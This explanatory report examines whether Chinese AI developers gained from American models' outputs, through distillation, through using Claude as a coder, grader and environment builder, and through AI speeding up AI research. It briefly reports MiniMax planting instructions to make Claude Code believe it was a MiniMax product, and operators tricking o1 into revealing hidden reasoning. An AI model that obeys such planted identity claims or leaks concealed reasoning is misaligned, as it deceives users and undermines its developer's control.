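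A large gain can also leave few traces. A developer can rewrite the answers before training, or use the stronger model only as a grader. It can also hide a trace after release. Kimi K3 no longer identified itself as Claude when the researchers repeated their test three days later, though it was presumably just as capable. Moonshot had probably changed something on its servers.

To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's answers, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Outsiders can do this with small open models, but for a model like K3 they lack the rest of the training data and usually the computing power.

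## Did DeepSeek's R1 learn to reason from American models?

R1 probably didn't learn to reason from American models, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek has published a training method that doesn't need another developer's reasoning traces, and other researchers have made similar methods work on smaller models. But people who say that DeepSeek copied ChatGPT can mean several things. DeepSeek admits that R1's training data included ChatGPT answers that were already on the web. It may also have collected OpenAI's answers deliberately, though the public evidence for this is much weaker. Most of the evidence is against the boldest claim, that R1 couldn't have learned to reason so well without OpenAI's models.

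### How DeepSeek says it trained R1

DeepSeek describes R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper it released in January 2025 and later revised for *Nature*. The company started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3-Base has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

DeepSeek then trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. A program compared its final answers with the correct ones, or ran its code against tests. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts.

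The training method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If the 16 attempts earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, attempt i gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that four attempts are correct, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

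Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that this works only if the base model already guesses reasonably well, because it learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail. V3-Base was good enough, solving 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on a typical attempt. For a problem with exactly that chance of success, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 93% of the time.

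RL raised R1-Zero's score on this exam from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. R1-Zero also did better than 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. Its solutions grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

But R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To fix this, DeepSeek collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had human annotators and V3 (the chat model made from V3-Base) rewrite them in a more natural style. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten solutions and applied RL. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct solutions to new problems. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole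 collection, and finished with another round of RL.

The table shows the scores along the way. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| V3-Base with the starting examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
| The same model after RL | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
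| V3-Base with all 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| The same model after RL (R1) | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was almost as good as R1 at mathematics. R1's later training stages improved its programming and, above all, its general replies. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, concluded from R1-Zero that a model needs fine-tuning to reason across a wider range of subjects. If another company's answers helped R1, they probably helped more in these areas than in mathematics.

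The table also shows why people suspected copying. A few thousand traces raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and 800,000 examples raised it to 78.1%. DeepSeek says its own models wrote the reasoning in these examples, but traces from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, might have worked just as well, so R1's scores alone can't show which model wrote the reasoning.

R1-Zero is therefore the most important part of DeepSeek's account. Anyone can download and test it, but its weights don't show how DeepSeek trained it. Its habit of mixing languages is weak evidence that DeepSeek is telling the truth, because a model trained to copy polished English traces would be less likely to mix languages.

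### The accusation of January 2025

Nine days after R1's release, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might have links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. According to The Decoder, Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts.

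OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation, but Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted that OpenAI had not provided proof. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also said that OpenAI had evidence, according to Nolan's (2025) *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*.

Even if DeepSeek collected this data, it is not obvious how the data could have taught R1 to reason. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 but hid its reasoning traces, which a model learning from o1 would need most.

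GPT-4o did show its working, but DeepSeek can't have produced R1's long and successful reasoning just by imitating it. GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, fewer than V3-Base did before any RL. The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), also compares GPT-4o with R1 on 366 problems from other mathematics competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%.

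DeepSeek could have learned from o1 in less direct ways. It could have used o1's answers to check its own model's work, or had another model invent reasoning to fit them. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of asking Claude for this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek could also have tricked o1 into revealing its traces, as OpenAI says other operators did with its models in 2026. But nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek did any of this with o1 in 2024.

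DeepSeek says the full version of o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so it took that model's test scores from OpenAI's reports. This is weak evidence that R1 didn't learn from American models, because proxy services exist to get around such restrictions. DeepSeek's paper also gives scores for the smaller o1-mini on several Chinese-language tests, which DeepSeek presumably ran itself.

DeepSeek may well have collected some of OpenAI's answers in 2024. Later accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic make this more plausible, but they mostly concern models after the original R1, and the joint advisory's dates are too unreliable to show whether any collection happened in time for it. The public case that DeepSeek deliberately collected answers in time for R1 still depends on anonymous sources describing accounts that might have belonged to DeepSeek.

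### What DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers

The Nature paper appeared on 17 September 2025, after reviewers asked DeepSeek about its training data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but admitted that V3-Base had learned from whatever AI-generated text was already on the web.

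In the revised paper, DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained a "significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models. It says it did not intentionally add such answers during the "cooldown", the final phase of pretraining.

This is the best-supported of the three claims, since DeepSeek admits it, but it doesn't set DeepSeek apart from other developers. The public pretraining data for the American model OLMo-3 mentions ChatGPT millions of times. DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1 came out. If that is right, V3-Base could have learned from the web pages how GPT-4 explains a solution, but the pages couldn't have contained o1's reasoning.

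ChatGPT's answers may still have helped. Kambhampati's point about good guessers applies because ChatGPT's worked solutions on the web could have made V3-Base better at guessing before RL began, though outsiders can't measure how much better.

DeepSeek's denial is narrower than the accusation. It covers reasoning examples, while the statement about web pages covers only pretraining. Neither covers the 200,000 non-reasoning examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek could have deliberately included OpenAI's answers in those examples without contradicting anything it told the reviewers. It could also have used an OpenAI model to grade answers or write questions.

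Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a modest standard, because a paper can rarely prove what wasn't in the training data. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be 100% sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them, because other laboratories had tried to replicate it.

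DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a commentary that criticises DeepSeek for this and for making the work hard to reproduce. DeepSeek says it licenses some data from outside suppliers, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. This data could include answers from other models, possibly without DeepSeek's knowledge.

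### Can RL produce reasoning without a teacher?

If other developers can produce strong reasoning by RL alone, R1 didn't need OpenAI's traces, whether or not DeepSeek had any. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that base model in August 2024, a month before o1, so it can't have learned from o1, though it may have seen answers from older OpenAI models. RL raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 exam, held after both models came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

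DeepSeek ran that experiment itself, so independent results are more convincing. Javaheri and colleagues used RL alone to quadruple the mathematics score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which also came out before o1. This confirms that RL can greatly improve mathematical reasoning without a teacher's solutions, though it doesn't replicate R1, which is far larger and can solve harder problems.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in 2026 that R1-Zero had already shown that starting examples are helpful but not required. A developer without them can have its model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successes and repeat. Millidge also mentions a recent Microsoft model that learned to reason without another model's traces, but doubts that Microsoft removed every trace from its data, since the web is now full of them. For the same reason, experiments with recent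 base models are less informative about R1 than experiments with base models older than o1.

RL doesn't work equally well on every base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight one brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Pure RL succeeded only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion weights or more. (Qwen2-Math-7B is an exception, perhaps because Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics.)

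Distillation can also work much better than RL when a strong teacher is available. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by RL for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. So if DeepSeek had somehow obtained o1's traces, they would probably have been useful. But this experiment used a much smaller model than V3-Base, and R1-Zero's score of 77.9% suggests that the larger model needed a teacher less.

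Together, these results make it unlikely that R1's mathematical reasoning depended on OpenAI's traces. They are less conclusive for programming, where R1 scored 16 percentage points higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench, and for general conversation, where there is no simple way to check answers during RL.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Some people saw R1's low cost as a sign of copying. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, suggests that DeepSeek may have used Western models to speed up training instead of relying on its own hardware.

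The widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers the training of V3, not R1. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1 until September 2025. It calculated both costs by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3-Base | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
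| Turning it into the chat model V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The first three rows add up to $5.576 million for V3, and the last three to $294,000 for R1. DeepSeek says the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. The R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips, and neither figure includes salaries. Comparing them with the total cost of developing an American model is therefore misleading. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million, but he didn't specify what that included.

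DeepSeek's reported costs are plausible for the final training runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that it should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The RL costs aren't extraordinary either. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on the RL stage of its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). DeepSeek's hardware is less certain. American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of the more powerful H100 chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used H800s it acquired lawfully.

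Copying would not explain the low $5.6 million figure. About 96% of it went on pretraining, and processing 14.8 trillion tokens costs the same whoever wrote them. Answers from a better model might have spared DeepSeek some research and failed experiments, but the $5.6 million doesn't include their cost.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading for a different reason. They say it omits the "true cost" of data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation, but they don't estimate that cost. Buying the answers would have been fairly cheap. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $260,000 at $60 per million. The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to create equally good data itself. DeepSeek says it did create the data itself, using the 5,000 chip-hours in the table in addition to the RL runs for the models that wrote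 the data.

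## Does using a model as a worker help a rival as much as copying it?

It might, but nobody has measured the two benefits in a way that allows a comparison. A rival can have an American model write code, build practice tasks, grade answers and clean data. This can speed up development even if the rival never trains on the model's text. Outside evaluators think this kind of AI help explains most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. A Chinese developer probably gains less from Claude than Anthropic does, because the developer's own models can do some of the same work.

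### What Claude did for Chinese developers

In its September report, Anthropic describes this kind of work as well as the copying. It says Alibaba used Claude to research model architecture and to help build internal systems and environments for reinforcement learning (RL). An environment is a task that a model can practise repeatedly. For a coding model, it might contain faulty software, the tools to repair it, and tests to check whether the repair works.

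Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solve them and implement tests, which is most of what an environment needs. A solution is useful even if no model trains on it, because it shows that the task is possible and that the tests accept a correct answer. Xiaomi started from transcripts of coding sessions. These record which files a model opened and what it changed, but another model needs the files themselves to practise on, so Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct the programmers' working environments.

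A student model can learn more from an environment than from a saved answer. The saved answer is the same text every time, but in an environment the student can make 16 attempts, then 16 different ones after training has changed its weights.

Zhipu mainly used Claude to clean data. Of its 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June, only 770,609 passed through the system that cleaned up Claude's extracted reasoning. If most of the 3 million were for cleaning, Zhipu must have had other cleaning steps too. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter training data, which may not have helped much. When Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to remove wrong answers from a training set, models trained on the filtered data did no better than models trained on a random selection.

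SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and run the training. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine code for internal projects. The agencies say MiniMax also planted instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, but they don't explain why. MiniMax may have wanted to use transcripts of the coding sessions as training data without teaching its own model to call itself Claude.

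Using a model as a worker can also overlap with copying it in other cases. Zhipu could have put Claude's solutions straight into a fine-tuning set. Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of imaginary conversations between a programmer and a model, which is distillation if Xiaomi trained on them. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies say how much time any of this saved.

### Grading instead of answering

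During RL, programs can check sums and run code, but they can't easily assess whether an explanation is clear, so developers often use another model as a judge. The judge reads the request and the attempt, often with a list of criteria, and returns a score.

Suppose a student writes four replies to a request, and Claude gives them 8, 5, 5 and 2 out of 10. The method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero subtracts the mean, 5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 2.1:

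$$A = (+1.4,\ 0,\ 0,\ -1.4).$$

Training then makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely. The student learns from replies it wrote itself, and Claude contributes only four numbers. If Claude had written a 500-token reply for the student to imitate, the student would have received a separate correction for each token.

A student can therefore become better than its judge at tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. Imitation trains the student to give the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. But a judge can't introduce a method that the student never tries. If all four replies take the same wrong approach and score 2, none is better than the average, so the student learns nothing. A worked solution from the teacher would have shown it the right approach.

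Some of a judge's errors are harmless. If Claude gives every reply two points too many, the mean also rises by two and the result is the same. But if it gives extra points to long replies, the student learns to write long replies. A better judge is valuable mainly because it makes fewer errors that favor some replies over others.

Using a model to grade a whole training run would take many requests, but it is possible. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, which DeepSeek checked with programs. If a model compared all 16 attempts at each problem in one request, grading them would take about 330,000 exchanges, a tenth of the number Anthropic counted for Zhipu. A developer could also collect a smaller set of grades from Claude and train its own model to predict them, which would distill Claude's judgement without copying its answers.

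### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic, which uses Claude in its own work, reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Its *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Infobae reported in October that the company's securities filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ slightly, but research can hardly have become five times faster in one summer, so the amount of code is a poor measure of progress.

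Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the earlier figure to estimate the change in researchers' total output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that output had more than doubled under every economic model considered. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption is doubtful if AI writes longer code for the same job.

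In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

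The 26% figure relies on Claude to rate Claude, and it also doesn't measure how valuable the work was. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools and asked about speed and value separately. Measures of speed can exaggerate the benefit, because people also use AI for quick tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR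 guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings 0.9 years of extra progress. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it adds nearly nine months of progress a year. At the lower figure of 1.4 times, the same share comes to about four months. Outsiders can't check the calculation properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

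Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building later models a major factor in the company's recent gains.

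AI does worse when it has to come up with the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test, in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

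This weakness matters less to a rival trying to catch up. Such a rival can make a lot of progress by building things that others have already described, and the agents are good at engineering. Two newer models in Epoch's test already knew of the human method and did better, though they still didn't fully solve the task. A follower could therefore gain more than a leader from the same model. But the follower may not have the same model, since Anthropic's staff can use unreleased versions.

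### From faster researchers to faster progress

A laboratory's progress speeds up by less than its researchers' work, because progress also depends on chips. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because developers find better methods and because they use more computing power for training. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' time and chips for experiments. If these two matter equally, a simplified version of the argument is

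$$\text{pace} = m\sqrt{L \cdot E} + c.$$

Here L is how fast researchers work and E is the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. Better methods contribute m, and growth in training computation contributes c. The results below assume that m and c are equal and that E stays at 1.

| Researchers' speed | Pace of finding better methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× |
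| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |

By this reasoning, Cotra thinks that doubling Anthropic's overall pace required a four- to ninefold speed-up in researchers' work, and perhaps tenfold by now, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold speed-up would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author thought this very unlikely when the essay appeared.

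The formula also suggests why AI workers might appeal to a developer short of chips. With a quarter of the experimental computing power (E = 1/4), a developer finds better methods at half the pace. According to the formula, a fourfold speed-up in its researchers' work would make up the whole difference. In practice it would probably make up less, because a team with ten new ideas a day gains little if its chips can test only one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further. However, Anthropic redacted that analysis, and a Chinese developer with fewer chips could reach a bottleneck sooner.

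### Using Chinese models for the same work

The benefit to a Chinese developer depends on how much better the American model is than the next best worker the developer could use. Nobody has published the real figures, but suppose Claude makes the developer's researchers four times as fast, while the developer's own model would make them three times as fast. In the formula above, with m and c equal, using Claude instead makes overall progress about 10% faster, which saves around five weeks a year. If the developer's own model made its researchers only 1.5 times as fast, using Claude would make overall progress about 35% faster.

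Chinese models can do some of the work. DeepSeek used its own V3 to rewrite R1-Zero's solutions and to compare pairs of replies, then used those comparisons to train a model that scored R1's answers. Cleaning text and grading answers against a known solution are fairly easy jobs, and any developer can download a capable open-weight model to do them. A coding agent that can work for hours on unfamiliar software is probably harder to replace.

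Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi all make coding models, yet they went to some trouble to use Claude, which suggests that they found it better or cheaper than their own. A developer might use Claude even if it were no better, because a proxy service with stolen keys can sell access below the official price. Work done through an API also runs on the provider's chips, which leaves more of the developer's own chips free for training.

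### The same requests as everyone else

Ordinary customers use these models for similar work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An engineer at MiniMax who wants to fix a slow data-loading program may send much the same request as an engineer at a bank.

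In their terms of service, Anthropic forbids customers to build competing products with Claude, and OpenAI forbids using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell to Chinese companies. These rules are hard to enforce against someone who only wants help with code. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, which could reveal a team sharing one account. The finished model is unlikely to show that Claude helped build it, because a model that never trained on Claude's text wouldn't have learned from it to write like Claude or use its name.

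### What a fair comparison would take

A researcher could compare the two benefits by giving four teams the same base model and equal staff, chips and time. One team would train on a closed model's answers but get no other help from it. Another would use the closed model only for coding, grading and data work. A third would do both, and a fourth neither. All four could use the best open-weight models for anything else, so that the comparison would measure what the closed model added. The researcher would measure how long each team took to reach the same scores.

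The grading part would be much cheaper to test. Researchers could train the same student model on the same problems in two separate runs, with Claude as the judge in one and an open-weight model in the other. People would have to rate the final answers, since either judge might favour the student trained on its grades.

A test of whole research teams would be expensive, and the teams might not cooperate. In METR's (2026) trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, some participants held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, because they might have to do those tasks without it. METR thinks its estimate of the benefit was therefore probably too low.

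Providers could supply some of the missing evidence from their own logs. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba but doesn't say how many were for collecting reasoning and how many for building software or environments. Even a rough breakdown would show how much Alibaba used Claude as a worker, though not how much time that saved.

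## How much of China's progress came from American models' outputs?

Using American models' outputs probably saved Chinese developers some time and computing power, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. The evidence is consistent with anything from a negligible effect on a new model's general ability to a gain worth roughly half a year of progress. It doesn't support the US government's claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development.

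### A "critical core" or a useful start?

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim. Their September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development and says it makes that development significantly faster and cheaper. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. But a large campaign shows only that a company thought the outputs were worth collecting, and stolen keys and shared subscriptions made the outputs cheap. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little.

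Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his February 2026 reply to Anthropic's first accusations. He thought that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough text to improve their post-training (all the training after pretraining), but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. He didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in any of the three companies' post-training.

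After Kimi K3 came out in July, Lambert argued that American models' outputs were helping Chinese developers less than before. Good examples from a rival mattered more when supervised fine-tuning provided a far larger share of what a model gained after pretraining. He also doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning (RL), because it would cost too much and the grades would be too unreliable.

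Beren Millidge of Zyphra also thinks people have exaggerated the effect of distillation. A teacher model's solutions can help a model achieve its first successes in RL, but Millidge says getting those first successes is rarely what holds a developer back. The harder problems, which a developer has to solve itself, are building varied practice environments, stopping the model from cheating in them, and checking its answers reliably.

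This is a good argument against overrating copied answers, but it does less to show that access to Claude had little value, because Anthropic says Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude to help build exactly these environments and tests.

Other commentators fall in between. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs might let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

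### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of ability C should then score about

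$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

Epoch AI chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 157 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 157 would score 50% and one with an ECI of 162 would score 73%.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores for models that were the best in China when they came out. The last column gives a range because no American model has exactly the same score. The shorter time starts from the first American model that scored higher, and the longer one from the last record-setting American model that scored lower.

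| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Best American ECI then | Gap in points | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | 128.8 | 3 | over 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 136.6 | 8 | 3.0–4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 10 | 3.5–6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 147.5 | 3 | 3.3–3.8 |
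| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 7 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 161.7 | 8 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5 | 4.4–5.3 |

The same gap in points can represent different lengths of time, depending on how fast the best American scores are rising. In June 2024, Qwen2-72B was only three points behind GPT-4o, but it still scored slightly below the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The best American scores had risen so slowly since then that a three-point gap meant a lag of more than a year. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the American record has risen by about 14 points a year.

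The best American model in July was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Claude Opus 5, released a week after K3, scored 161.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1. K3's margin of error, 154.7 to 159.7, barely overlaps with Fable 5's, so K3 was very probably behind. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these figures describe the gap only as of summer 2026.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It revises old scores as new results arrive, which can change the gap between two models' scores by a couple of points. Kimi K2 Thinking was nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in an earlier set of scores and is seven points behind in the current set.

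Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also show a gap. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. That November, it called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind. A CAISI test from April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). V4 Pro's ECI score implies a similar gap, since GPT-5 had passed that score eight and a half months earlier.

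CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results for Kimi K3 only on cybersecurity. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 averaged 11. In a test using 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control 20 times on average, while K3 never did.

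K3 looks much closer to the American models on some other measures. On an index from Artificial Analysis, scaling01 estimates that it is only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index. These skills are useful, but developers can readily improve them through RL. K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12.

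Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global (2026). This looks even smaller than the gap on the ECI but doesn't contradict it, because a small percentage difference in score can represent months of work.

### How much text did Alibaba collect?

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. Applying the same assumption to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba gives

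$$151 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 \approx 1.5 \text{ trillion}$$

tokens at the low end, and 3.8 trillion at the high end. The table compares this with some training sets. Olmo 3 is an open American model that Lambert worked on.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| R1's fine-tuning examples | 4.3 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, as reported in February | 150–400 billion |
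| Alibaba's exchanges, on the same assumption | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| V3-Base's pretraining text | 14.8 trillion |

On this estimate, Alibaba collected at least 75 times as much text as Olmo 3's developers used for fine-tuning, and between a tenth and a quarter of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base. But most of that text may have been repeated, because each request from a coding agent normally includes the whole conversation so far.

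Imagine a session that starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step, Claude writes 500 tokens and the customer's machine returns another 500. The first request contains 5,000 tokens, the second 6,000, and the fortieth 44,000. All 40 requests add up to

$$40 \times 5{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times (0+1+\dots+39) = 980{,}000$$

tokens. Claude's replies add 20,000, which brings the total to a million, or 25,000 per exchange. This matches the top of Lambert's range, yet the session contains only about 45,000 tokens of different text, and Claude wrote fewer than half of those. Longer sessions are even more repetitive, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

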